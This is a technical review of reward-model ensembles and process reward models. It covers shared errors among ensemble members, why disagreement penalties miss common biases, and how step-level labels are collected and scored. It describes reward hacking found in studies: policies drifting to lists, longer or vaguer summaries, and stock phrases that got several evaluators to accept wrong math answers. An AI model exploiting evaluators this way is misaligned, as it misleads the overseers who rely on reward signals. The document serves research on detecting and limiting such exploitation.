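Averaging several reward models removes an error only to the extent that the models err differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much the errors differ when all the models learn from the same human preferences. Their ensembles beat single reward models, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble they examined. Coste and colleagues had also found, two months earlier, that ensembles beat single reward models.

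Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share everything learned in pretraining. To get more variety, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 networks from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They grouped these into pretrain ensembles, whose five members have different pretraining seeds, and fine-tune ensembles, whose five members share one pretrained network.

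The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as an assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For news summaries, they learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other.

Reward models of the same size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about which summary was best. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two models scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top score to the same one 40 percent of the time if they had different pretraining seeds and 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained network.

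The scores also differed when one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries. By that model's own scoring, the chosen summary beat a random one by 2.21 points. The margin was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretrained network, and 1.68 points when scored by the others. About 0.53 points of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with different pretrained networks, and less than half of that disappeared under models with the same one. This comparison cannot detect an error that all 25 models make.

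The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the best-of-n response above one from the starting policy. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant replies.

| Task and reward model size | One reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
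| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row, but a single 770-million-parameter model beat any ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, even though the five together have more parameters. The plain mean was usually best or close to it, and the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation gave similar results.

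With PPO, pretrain ensembles delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on Reddit summaries. With reward models of 770 million parameters, the larger model's average score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for a fine-tune ensemble, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for a pretrain ensemble. With the smallest reward models, the score fell even for the pretrain ensemble, from −0.34 to −0.82.

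These scores may be too high for all the policies, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was used to check. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, also rated the ensembles' responses higher, but its judgments showed more overoptimization under PPO.

### Lists, length and copied text

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' outputs during training with the responses in the preference data to see what the policies had learned to exploit. They used the mean score from pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter models as the reward.

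By the end of training, about half of the assistant policy's replies were lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries, rewarded for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

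The evidence that all members share these errors is stronger for some hacks than for others. Only three of the five reward models produced the surge in lists when used alone, so the ensemble's mean seems to have followed the majority, and a stricter rule for combining scores might have prevented the surge. All five produced the longer news summaries. The comparison establishes that the policies' outputs had moved far from anything the raters had seen, but human judges didn't assess how much worse the lists or longer summaries were, so some of the change could have been harmless.

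Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so a reward model could reasonably learn to score slightly longer summaries slightly higher. The data contain hardly any evidence about summaries twice as long, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Ensemble members with the same architecture and training comparisons can easily extend the trend in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases close to the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization takes the policy.

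Combining reward models from different developers could remove some of these errors. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of responses of about the same length, one good and one with a deliberate flaw. For one type of fake authority, the smallest model failed to prefer the good response in 66 percent of pairs and the largest in under 2 percent. For one type of broken reasoning, however, each of the eight failed in between 21 and 54 percent of pairs. These percentages don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs, which affects how much combining them would help.

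### The effective number of members

The loss from shared errors follows from a short calculation. Suppose that an ensemble has J members, that each member's error has variance σ² across responses, and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the mean score is the sum of the J errors divided by J. Its variance adds up J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by J²:

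variance of the mean's error = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

For J = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the bracket is 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.20. Setting the variance equal to σ²/J_eff gives the number of independent members that would do as well:

J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

In the example this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding members shrinks the 1/J term toward zero, but the variance never falls below ρσ², which is 0.6σ² here, so even a thousand such reward models are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

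Studies of language models as judges have measured correlations below 0.6, but their panels were still equivalent to far fewer independent judges than they contained. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

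*SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. But even if every pair of judges correlated at 0.34, an unlimited number of judges would provide only about three effective votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided 3.51 effective votes, and differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

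These panels judged fixed sets of items. Training against a panel pushes the policy toward responses that the whole panel overrates, so the members' errors could be more correlated on those responses than on the fixed sets.

### Why disagreement gives no warning

A penalty on disagreement cannot detect an error that every member makes. Write member j's score for a response as

r_j = q + c + u_j,

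where q is true quality, c is the shared error and u_j is the member's own error. Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the mean score:

r_j − r̄ = u_j − ū.

Subtracting one reward model's score from another's cancels both the response's true quality and any error the models share. If five reward models score a response 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, they may be scoring a response of quality 3 accurately, or they may all be overrating a response of quality 1 by about 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an unreviewed preprint from August 2026. Separating the two cases takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a known answer, or an extra assumption about the errors.

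The average disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For five members with ρ = 0.6, it is 0.32σ², and the error of the mean has variance 0.68σ². If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² while the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.92σ². Greater correlation therefore makes the mean score less reliable while making it look more certain.

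Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how closely disagreement between ensemble members tracks error. They trained a reward model on all of the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. Every member started from the same pretrained network, but each had its own random final layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the error of the ensemble's prediction.

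The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42. Disagreement explained an estimated no more than 13 percent of the variation in error. Error was measured against a reference that was itself a learned model, so any mistakes it shared with the ensemble did not count as errors.

Disagreement was also a poor guide to which comparisons people should label next. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added to the training set the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, this worked no better than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues had found a similar method useful in about three quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks, where they trained reward models from scratch. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained network caused the difference,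 and the later advantage of pretrain ensembles supports this explanation. However, Gleave and Irving tested only summarization, where random selection may work well.

### How selection amplifies the remaining error

A response selected for its high score tends to have a large positive error. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's error and K the number of candidates. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the bound that Aouad and colleagues used for the maximum of many draws also applies here: the largest error is on average at most √(2v log K). On average, then, the ensemble overrates the response it selects by at most this much, apart from any error that raises every response to the prompt equally, and the true quality of that response falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice as much.

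With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the bound on overrating is 2.63 points for a single reward model, 2.17 for five members with ρ = 0.6 and 1.18 for five independent members. Sampling more candidates can cancel this reduction. The correlated ensemble's bound reaches 2.63 at about 160 candidates, and the independent ensemble's at 32⁵, or about 34 million. These are upper limits, and the actual errors may be smaller. The proof allows some searches in which later candidates depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits. PPO can break that condition by moving the policy to responses that the reward models score less reliably.

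In one test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab also combined four models from three families and used a separate Llama-based reward model to score quality. The ensemble's effective size was only about 1.5. When two small language models generated 32 candidates per prompt, moving from one reward model to four cut the overrating of the selected response by 33 and 46 percent, but cut the shortfall in quality by only 10 and 16 percent. The comparison is loose because it covers only one set of four models and one single model.

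The estimated effective size may also be too low, because errors in the Llama model used as the reference look exactly like errors shared by all the members. If the Llama model overrates a response by η, every member's measured error is too low by η. Good reference models are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two reward models from different families had a correlation of −0.21.

Afrin and Shihab avoided this difficulty by using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with known answers. They formed all 31 possible ensembles from five reward models. The full ensemble selected a correct answer on 10 percent of the 120 test questions, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single models (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8). At least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct on about 37 percent of the questions, so the ensemble usually missed a correct answer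 when there was one. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement was not reliably better than taking the mean. The small policy that wrote the candidates solved only 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so this is a narrow test of reward models.

### Four evaluators that learned to accept wrong answers together

Training against an ensemble is a harder test of it than using it to select among candidates. In a January 2026 preprint, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K without showing it the answers. An evaluator model read each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

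When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy on the math problems again fell late in training while the average reward kept rising. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong.

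Averaging logarithms makes it difficult to get a high reward by exploiting errors in only some of the evaluators. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the average is −1.16, compared with −0.11 if all four give it 90 percent. The collapse is therefore unlikely to have come from errors in just one evaluator.

Still, the experiment tested the ensemble under unfavourable conditions. One member was the model in training, whose judgement could change along with its answers. Another, SmolLM3, had already caused accuracy to fall when used alone. Training also used no KL penalty. A small amount of outside evidence worked much better than extra evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator's instructions included the correct answer for 10 percent of the training prompts, and it declined only slightly with 1 percent.

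### Why some ensembles did better

Across experiments, an ensemble usually beats its average member under best-of-n, which moves the policy only a few nats. Results conflict for longer reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization by combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty.

Their labels probably made this easier. A gold model supplied both the labels and the final measure of quality, so a bias in its preferences could not count as an error. When they added noise, they reversed labels at random, which does not favour any particular feature. Human labels can favour length or a confident tone consistently, and every member then learns the same bias. (Mistaken raters had a similar effect in the GPT-4o case.)

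Coste and colleagues also trained their reward models on pairs of responses written by the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues used existing preference data in which other models had written most of the responses, so their reward models had to extrapolate sooner. They also ran PPO for longer, at 20,000 steps. Most of the runs by Coste and colleagues lasted 3,000 steps and the longest lasted 10,000, though the step counts are only roughly comparable because the training settings differed.

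All the members in the favourable experiment shared one pretrained network, which should have made their errors more alike, so diversity doesn't explain the better result. Still, diversity does seem to matter when other things are equal. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles built with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the network for each member, reduced reward hacking more than ensembles of linear heads. LoRA allows members to learn different features, which isn't possible with linear heads on a shared network.

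It is still unclear why penalizing disagreement helps in some experiments and not others. It clearly helped Coste and colleagues under PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues had mixed results on Reddit summaries in their runs with the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty. Subtracting the standard deviation improved the fine-tune ensemble's result from −1.31 to −1.19 but worsened the pretrain ensemble's from −0.82 to −0.96. The two studies used different penalty formulas and weights, and different reward model architectures. No experiment has changed the labels, the source of the responses and the length of training one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed to Coste and colleagues' more favourable result.

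## Human labels on each reasoning step

Ensemble members usually learn from judgements of whole responses, whereas a process reward model (PRM) learns from a judgement of every step in a solution. The method goes back to two experiments on mathematics problems, one at DeepMind in 2022 and one at OpenAI in 2023, which led to different conclusions about how much it helps.

### Final answers and reasoning at DeepMind

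In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured two kinds of error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems later used to test ensembles. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. In one example, a model calculating how many face masks a man uses every two days wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

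The researchers trained an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM), both of which gave a probability after every step. For the ORM, every step of a solution had the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and later steps as incorrect, so each label recorded whether the solution was correct so far.

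All the policies came from one 70-billion-parameter language model. One policy learned to imitate GSM8K's written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process feedback because the examples spell out each step. Another, given only five written solutions in its prompt, generated its own solutions and learned to imitate those that ended in the right answer. In the test, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer came from either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

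| Policy learned from | Vote | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Simple majority | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Written solutions | Simple majority | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | Weighted by ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Written solutions | Weighted by ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Written solutions | Weighted by PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |

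In brackets, the lower figure counts only solutions that both raters found faulty, and the upper figure counts those that either rater did.

With a simple majority vote, the two policies had nearly the same final-answer error, but the policy that had learned from right answers alone made reasoning errors much more often. The wide ranges show that these measurements are noisy, but the same pattern appears when the ORM weights the vote.

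The PRM hardly improved on the ORM. The ORM cut reasoning error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent even though it was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the network than working out the answer, and in mathematics a bad step usually makes the answer wrong. They don't expect this to hold in every domain. For example, if manipulating users raises their satisfaction ratings, outcome labels will favour manipulation.

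The experiment was a weak test of step labels because it had so few. Annotators had labelled 1,560 solutions, with 9,856 steps in all. To make up for this, the researchers started the PRM as a copy of the ORM, which had been trained on 96 solutions per problem. This shared starting point accounts for some of the similarity between the two reward models.

### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, which is much harder than GSM8K. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, with each step on its own line.

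Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. They knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution, because one might have biased them toward a particular method. For about 95 percent of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. This took about as much work as judging a whole solution, since a person who can't rely on the final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway.

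Lightman and colleagues looked for wrong solutions that seemed convincing, because labels on obviously wrong ones would have improved the reward model little. They sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with their best process reward model (PRM) so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring solutions that had a wrong final answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. They repeated this process for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between them.

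As a result, only about 14 percent of the labelled solutions were correct, although 73 percent of the labelled steps were. The selection targeted wrong answers, so it also left out most solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

From a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Retraining the model that chose the solutions brought no further benefit and was unstable for reasons they could not find.

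### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-n needs a single number for each solution. If the PRM gives the T steps of a solution the scores p₁, …, p_T, the usual choices are

product: S = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

minimum: S = the lowest of p₁, …, p_T

last value: S = p_T.

Suppose solution A has four steps and the third is wrong, while solution B is correct but the PRM gives each of its steps a probability of being correct slightly below 1.

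| Rule | A: 0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | B: 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Last value | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The product and the minimum rank B higher, but the last value ranks A higher because the fourth step looks fine on its own and the mistake before it no longer counts.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which follows from the way they labelled. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM was trained on a step only if every earlier step was acceptable. Its score for a step therefore estimates the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these scores estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct.

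Multiplying the step scores tends to penalize longer solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54. A five-step solution with four scores of 0.97 and one of 0.65 has a product of 0.58, so it ranks higher despite its doubtful step. Ranking by the minimum score would put the longer solution first, by 0.97 to 0.65. However, the minimum is the same whether a solution has one doubtful step or several equally doubtful ones.

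Each of DeepMind's labels records whether the solution is correct so far, so the last score already estimates whether the whole solution is correct, and multiplying the scores would count an early doubt several times. A score of 0.2 at the third step followed by 0.9 at the fourth would be inconsistent, because a solution that has already gone wrong is still wrong at the next step.

The best rule therefore depends on what the scores estimate. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the three rules on PRMs trained with different labels. The product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on PRM800K, while the last value worked better when the labels came from sampling ways to complete a solution, an automatic method described below.

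A PRM can also choose each step while the policy is still writing. When Uesato and colleagues tried this, final-answer error was about 1 percentage point higher than when choosing among whole solutions. Often all 96 candidates for the next step contained the same mistake, so there was no good one to choose.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

For the main test, Lightman and colleagues set aside 500 MATH problems and sampled 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM's top-scored solution had the right final answer on 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the ORM's top-scored solution and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

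The PRM was ahead at every n, and its lead grew with n. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9 percent, the ORM 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3. This suggests that the PRM's advantage extends beyond the kind of problem it was trained on.

In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues kept the policy fixed and used the reward models only to choose among its finished solutions, although OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, could suggest reinforcement learning because it describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Choosing from 1,860 solutions shifts the output distribution by at most about 6.5 nats, much less than PPO can, so the result doesn't show whether step scores remain reliable when a policy trains against them.

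### What the step labels add

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's success to labels that locate the error. An outcome label shows only that a solution is wrong, so the ORM has to infer where the error is by comparing many solutions. This is especially hard on difficult problems, where most solutions fail. If 90 percent of the solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong conveys log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, of information. If its first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning which step contains it conveys a further log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

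Step labels can also penalize wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. When labels come from checking the final answer, the face-mask solution counts as correct, and an ORM learns to score such solutions highly. A step label would mark the sentence about the days as a mistake.

The main test can't show how much either advantage contributed, because the two reward models learned from different data. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM, whose solutions were chosen for being misleading. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would also have been unfair, since most of the solutions in it are wrong. Adding them to the ORM's random samples didn't improve it.

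To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers, much as the gold reward model did in the overoptimization experiments. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and changed only the labels:

- step labels from the large PRM
- one label per solution from the large PRM
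- one label per solution from checking the final answer

Each reward model then chose the best of 500 solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. At the largest size, whole-solution labels from the large PRM also did noticeably better than final-answer checks. Since the step labels and whole-solution labels came from the same PRM, the gap between their results is good evidence that locating the error helps. Whole-solution labels probably did better than final-answer checks because the large PRM can reject solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which an answer check would accept.

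This comparison controls for the confounds fairly well. The experimenters judged the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the large PRM's mistakes did not count as correct. Still, a small PRM may learn more easily from another PRM's labels than from people's, which would exaggerate the benefit of step labels.

Lightman and colleagues think that the number of labels also explains why DeepMind saw so little difference. In their small-scale results, a reward model trained on a few solutions with step labels was about as good as one trained on many solutions with outcome labels, which resembles DeepMind's comparison. The model trained on step labels did better when both had plenty of data. Their explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different problems and policies, and neither team varied the number of human step labels.

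### PRM800K with a newer policy

Results with newer models are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions from a Qwen2.5 policy. Averaged over seven tests, its choices were correct 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for a majority vote. There is less to gain from a good reward model with eight solutions than with 1,860. The policy also came from a different family than the GPT-4 model that wrote the labelled solutions, so its mistakes may have differed from those in the PRM's training data.

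MATH no longer separates leading models well. Zhang and colleagues scored 87.1 percent on it by taking a majority vote over eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. When they used reward models to select solutions instead, the scores were all between 83 and 89 percent.

They also tested whether the PRM could find mistakes. It identified the first wrong step in 48 percent of faulty solutions to MATH problems and 30 percent of those to problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection. It accepted 90 percent of the correct MATH solutions. When the final answer was right but a step was wrong, it found the mistake in half of the 94 MATH cases and 28 percent of the 259 Omni-MATH cases. It may have missed so many partly because PRM800K was collected with a preference for wrong answers, which left few examples of right answers with a wrong step to learn from.

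These failures also affect how to read best-of-n results. These tests score only the final answer, so a PRM that rejects a right answer reached through faulty reasoning gets no credit and may score lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a PRM can locate errors as well as select right answers.

### The cost of human step labels

Labelling steps takes skilled people and a lot of checking. At DeepMind, 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators, and the researchers later discarded about a fifth of the labelled data because some annotators disagreed too often with the others. OpenAI collected nearly 1.1 million labels and discarded about a quarter, including those used only for quality checks. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes manual step labels as reliable but expensive.

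Labellers also have to understand the work they are judging. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where anyone can compare finished layouts by area and power consumption, but only an expert could judge the individual design decisions.

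## Labelling steps automatically

A language model can label the steps of a solution without human help if the problem has a known final answer. Researchers cut the solution off after a step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. The fraction that do is a Monte Carlo estimate (one based on random samples) of the chance of success from that point.

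*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled the steps in about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate eight completions per step. A "hard" label marks a step as good if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, while a "soft" label records the share that do. If three of the eight do, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

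Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on the hard labels and used it to choose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its choices were correct 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for an ORM and 39.4 percent for a majority vote. It also did better on MATH than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Their dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, and its labelled solutions came from models more like the ones they were testing.

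Completing a solution many times from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this with a method called OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. It starts from the middle of the solution. If any completion from there succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. Otherwise it moves to the first half. With eight completions at each point, a 16-step solution takes 4 × 8 = 32 completions instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the completions and searches them for errors, giving priority to those that failed from a point where most others succeeded.

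Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels and trained a PRM on them. They raised Gemini Pro's success rate on the 500 MATH problems from 51 to 69.4 percent by using the PRM to weight a majority vote, though some of that gain probably came from the voting itself.

### A chance of success is not correctness

Completions measure whether a model can still reach the answer after a step, which it can sometimes do even when the step is wrong. Suppose a model recovers from a certain wrong step 20 percent of the time, perhaps by noticing the mistake or by making a second one that cancels it. The probability that all eight completions fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. The hard label marks a step as good if any completion succeeds, so it mislabels this one about 83 percent of the time.

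The opposite error, labelling a correct step "bad", is common on hard problems, where the model may still be unlikely to reach the right answer after that step. The table gives the probability that a step gets a "good" label.

| Step | Chance that one completion succeeds | 4 completions | 8 completions | 16 completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but recoverable | 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Correct, on a hard problem | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |

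With more completions per step, fewer correct steps are marked wrong, but more wrong steps are marked correct. Wang and colleagues compared automatic labels with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. The hard labels were 86 percent accurate when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four completions per step, but accuracy fell with more completions because more wrong steps passed. The labels were clearly worse when the model writing the completions had not trained on the questions in the check, so accuracy on new, harder problems could be much lower than 86 percent.

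Soft labels don't solve this problem, because in the example they would average 0.2 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the correct one. A stricter rule doesn't help much either. If a good label required two successes out of eight, the wrong step would pass 50 percent of the time and the correct one only 6 percent. Zhang and colleagues, the Alibaba team that tested PRM800K with a newer policy, tried stricter thresholds on 3 million training examples. The PRM got worse as the threshold rose, so accepting a step after any success worked best.

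### ProcessBench: finding the first mistake

Best-of-n tests can hide these faults, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests directly whether a model can locate a mistake. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by 12 Qwen and Llama models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model under test must identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct.

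Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise supplied the reference labels. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge.

The score combines two accuracies. If a is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first mistake, and b is the percentage of correct solutions that it accepts, then

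F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A PRM that accepts everything has b = 100 and a = 0, so its F1 is 0. A PRM with a = 50 and b = 90 has an F1 of 64.

The annotations also show how often a right answer comes from flawed reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. A best-of-n test counts these flawed solutions as successes, and so does a labelling method that checks only the final answers of completions.

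### Completions, a judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProcessBench, compared PRMs trained on labels from completions, a language model judge and people. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, first using eight completions per step and then by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check each step. For human labels they used PRM800K, and they also tested the public Math-Shepherd labels. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on seven mathematics tests when each PRM chose among eight solutions, followed by its F1 on ProcessBench.

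| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

On the new data, the PRM trained on labels from completions did best in best-of-8 but was much worse at locating mistakes than the PRMs trained on labels from the judge or from humans. The best-of-8 scores differ by less than 2 points, and none of the PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2. The differences are much larger on ProcessBench, which tests locating mistakes.

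The judge's labels and the new completion labels make the fairest comparison because they cover the same solutions. The judge's labels were worse on GSM8K, where a model can usually reach the right answer from a correct step and fails from a wrong one, but much better on the harder problems. Human labels gave the best average with less than a third as many samples, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems. PRM800K's solutions also differ from the others, so the labels alone may not explain the whole advantage.

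Both kinds of completion error seem to affect the Omni-MATH results. The PRM trained on the new completion labels accepted only 54 percent of correct solutions, compared with 95 percent for the one trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if many correct steps had been labelled bad because no completion succeeded. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels accepted 95 percent of correct solutions but found the first mistake in only 4 percent of faulty ones.

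A comparison of two 72-billion-parameter reward models shows even more clearly that best-of-n scores are a poor measure of how well a model locates errors. Qwen's ORM scored 68.9 in best-of-8 and its best PRM scored 69.3, but on ProcessBench the ORM had an F1 of 38.9 and the PRM had 78.3. The ORM was slightly ahead in best-of-64 on a somewhat different set of tests, at 60.5 to 59.2.

Some PRMs may be scoring the answer more than the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues identified the lowest-scoring step in each solution, since that step largely determines the result when the overall score is the minimum or product of the step scores. For four public PRMs, the final step, which usually contains the answer, scored lowest in more than 40 percent of solutions. A developer who picks PRMs by their best-of-n results could favour this behaviour without noticing.

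### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if the completions and the judge agree on where the first mistake is. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 results hardly changed.

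To illustrate the filter's effect, the table gives the probability that the label is wrong for the two steps from the earlier example. It assumes that a judge catches the wrong step 80 percent of the time and accepts the correct one 95 percent of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of the completions.

| Step | Eight completions | Judge | Both, when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but recoverable | 83% | 20% | 55% |
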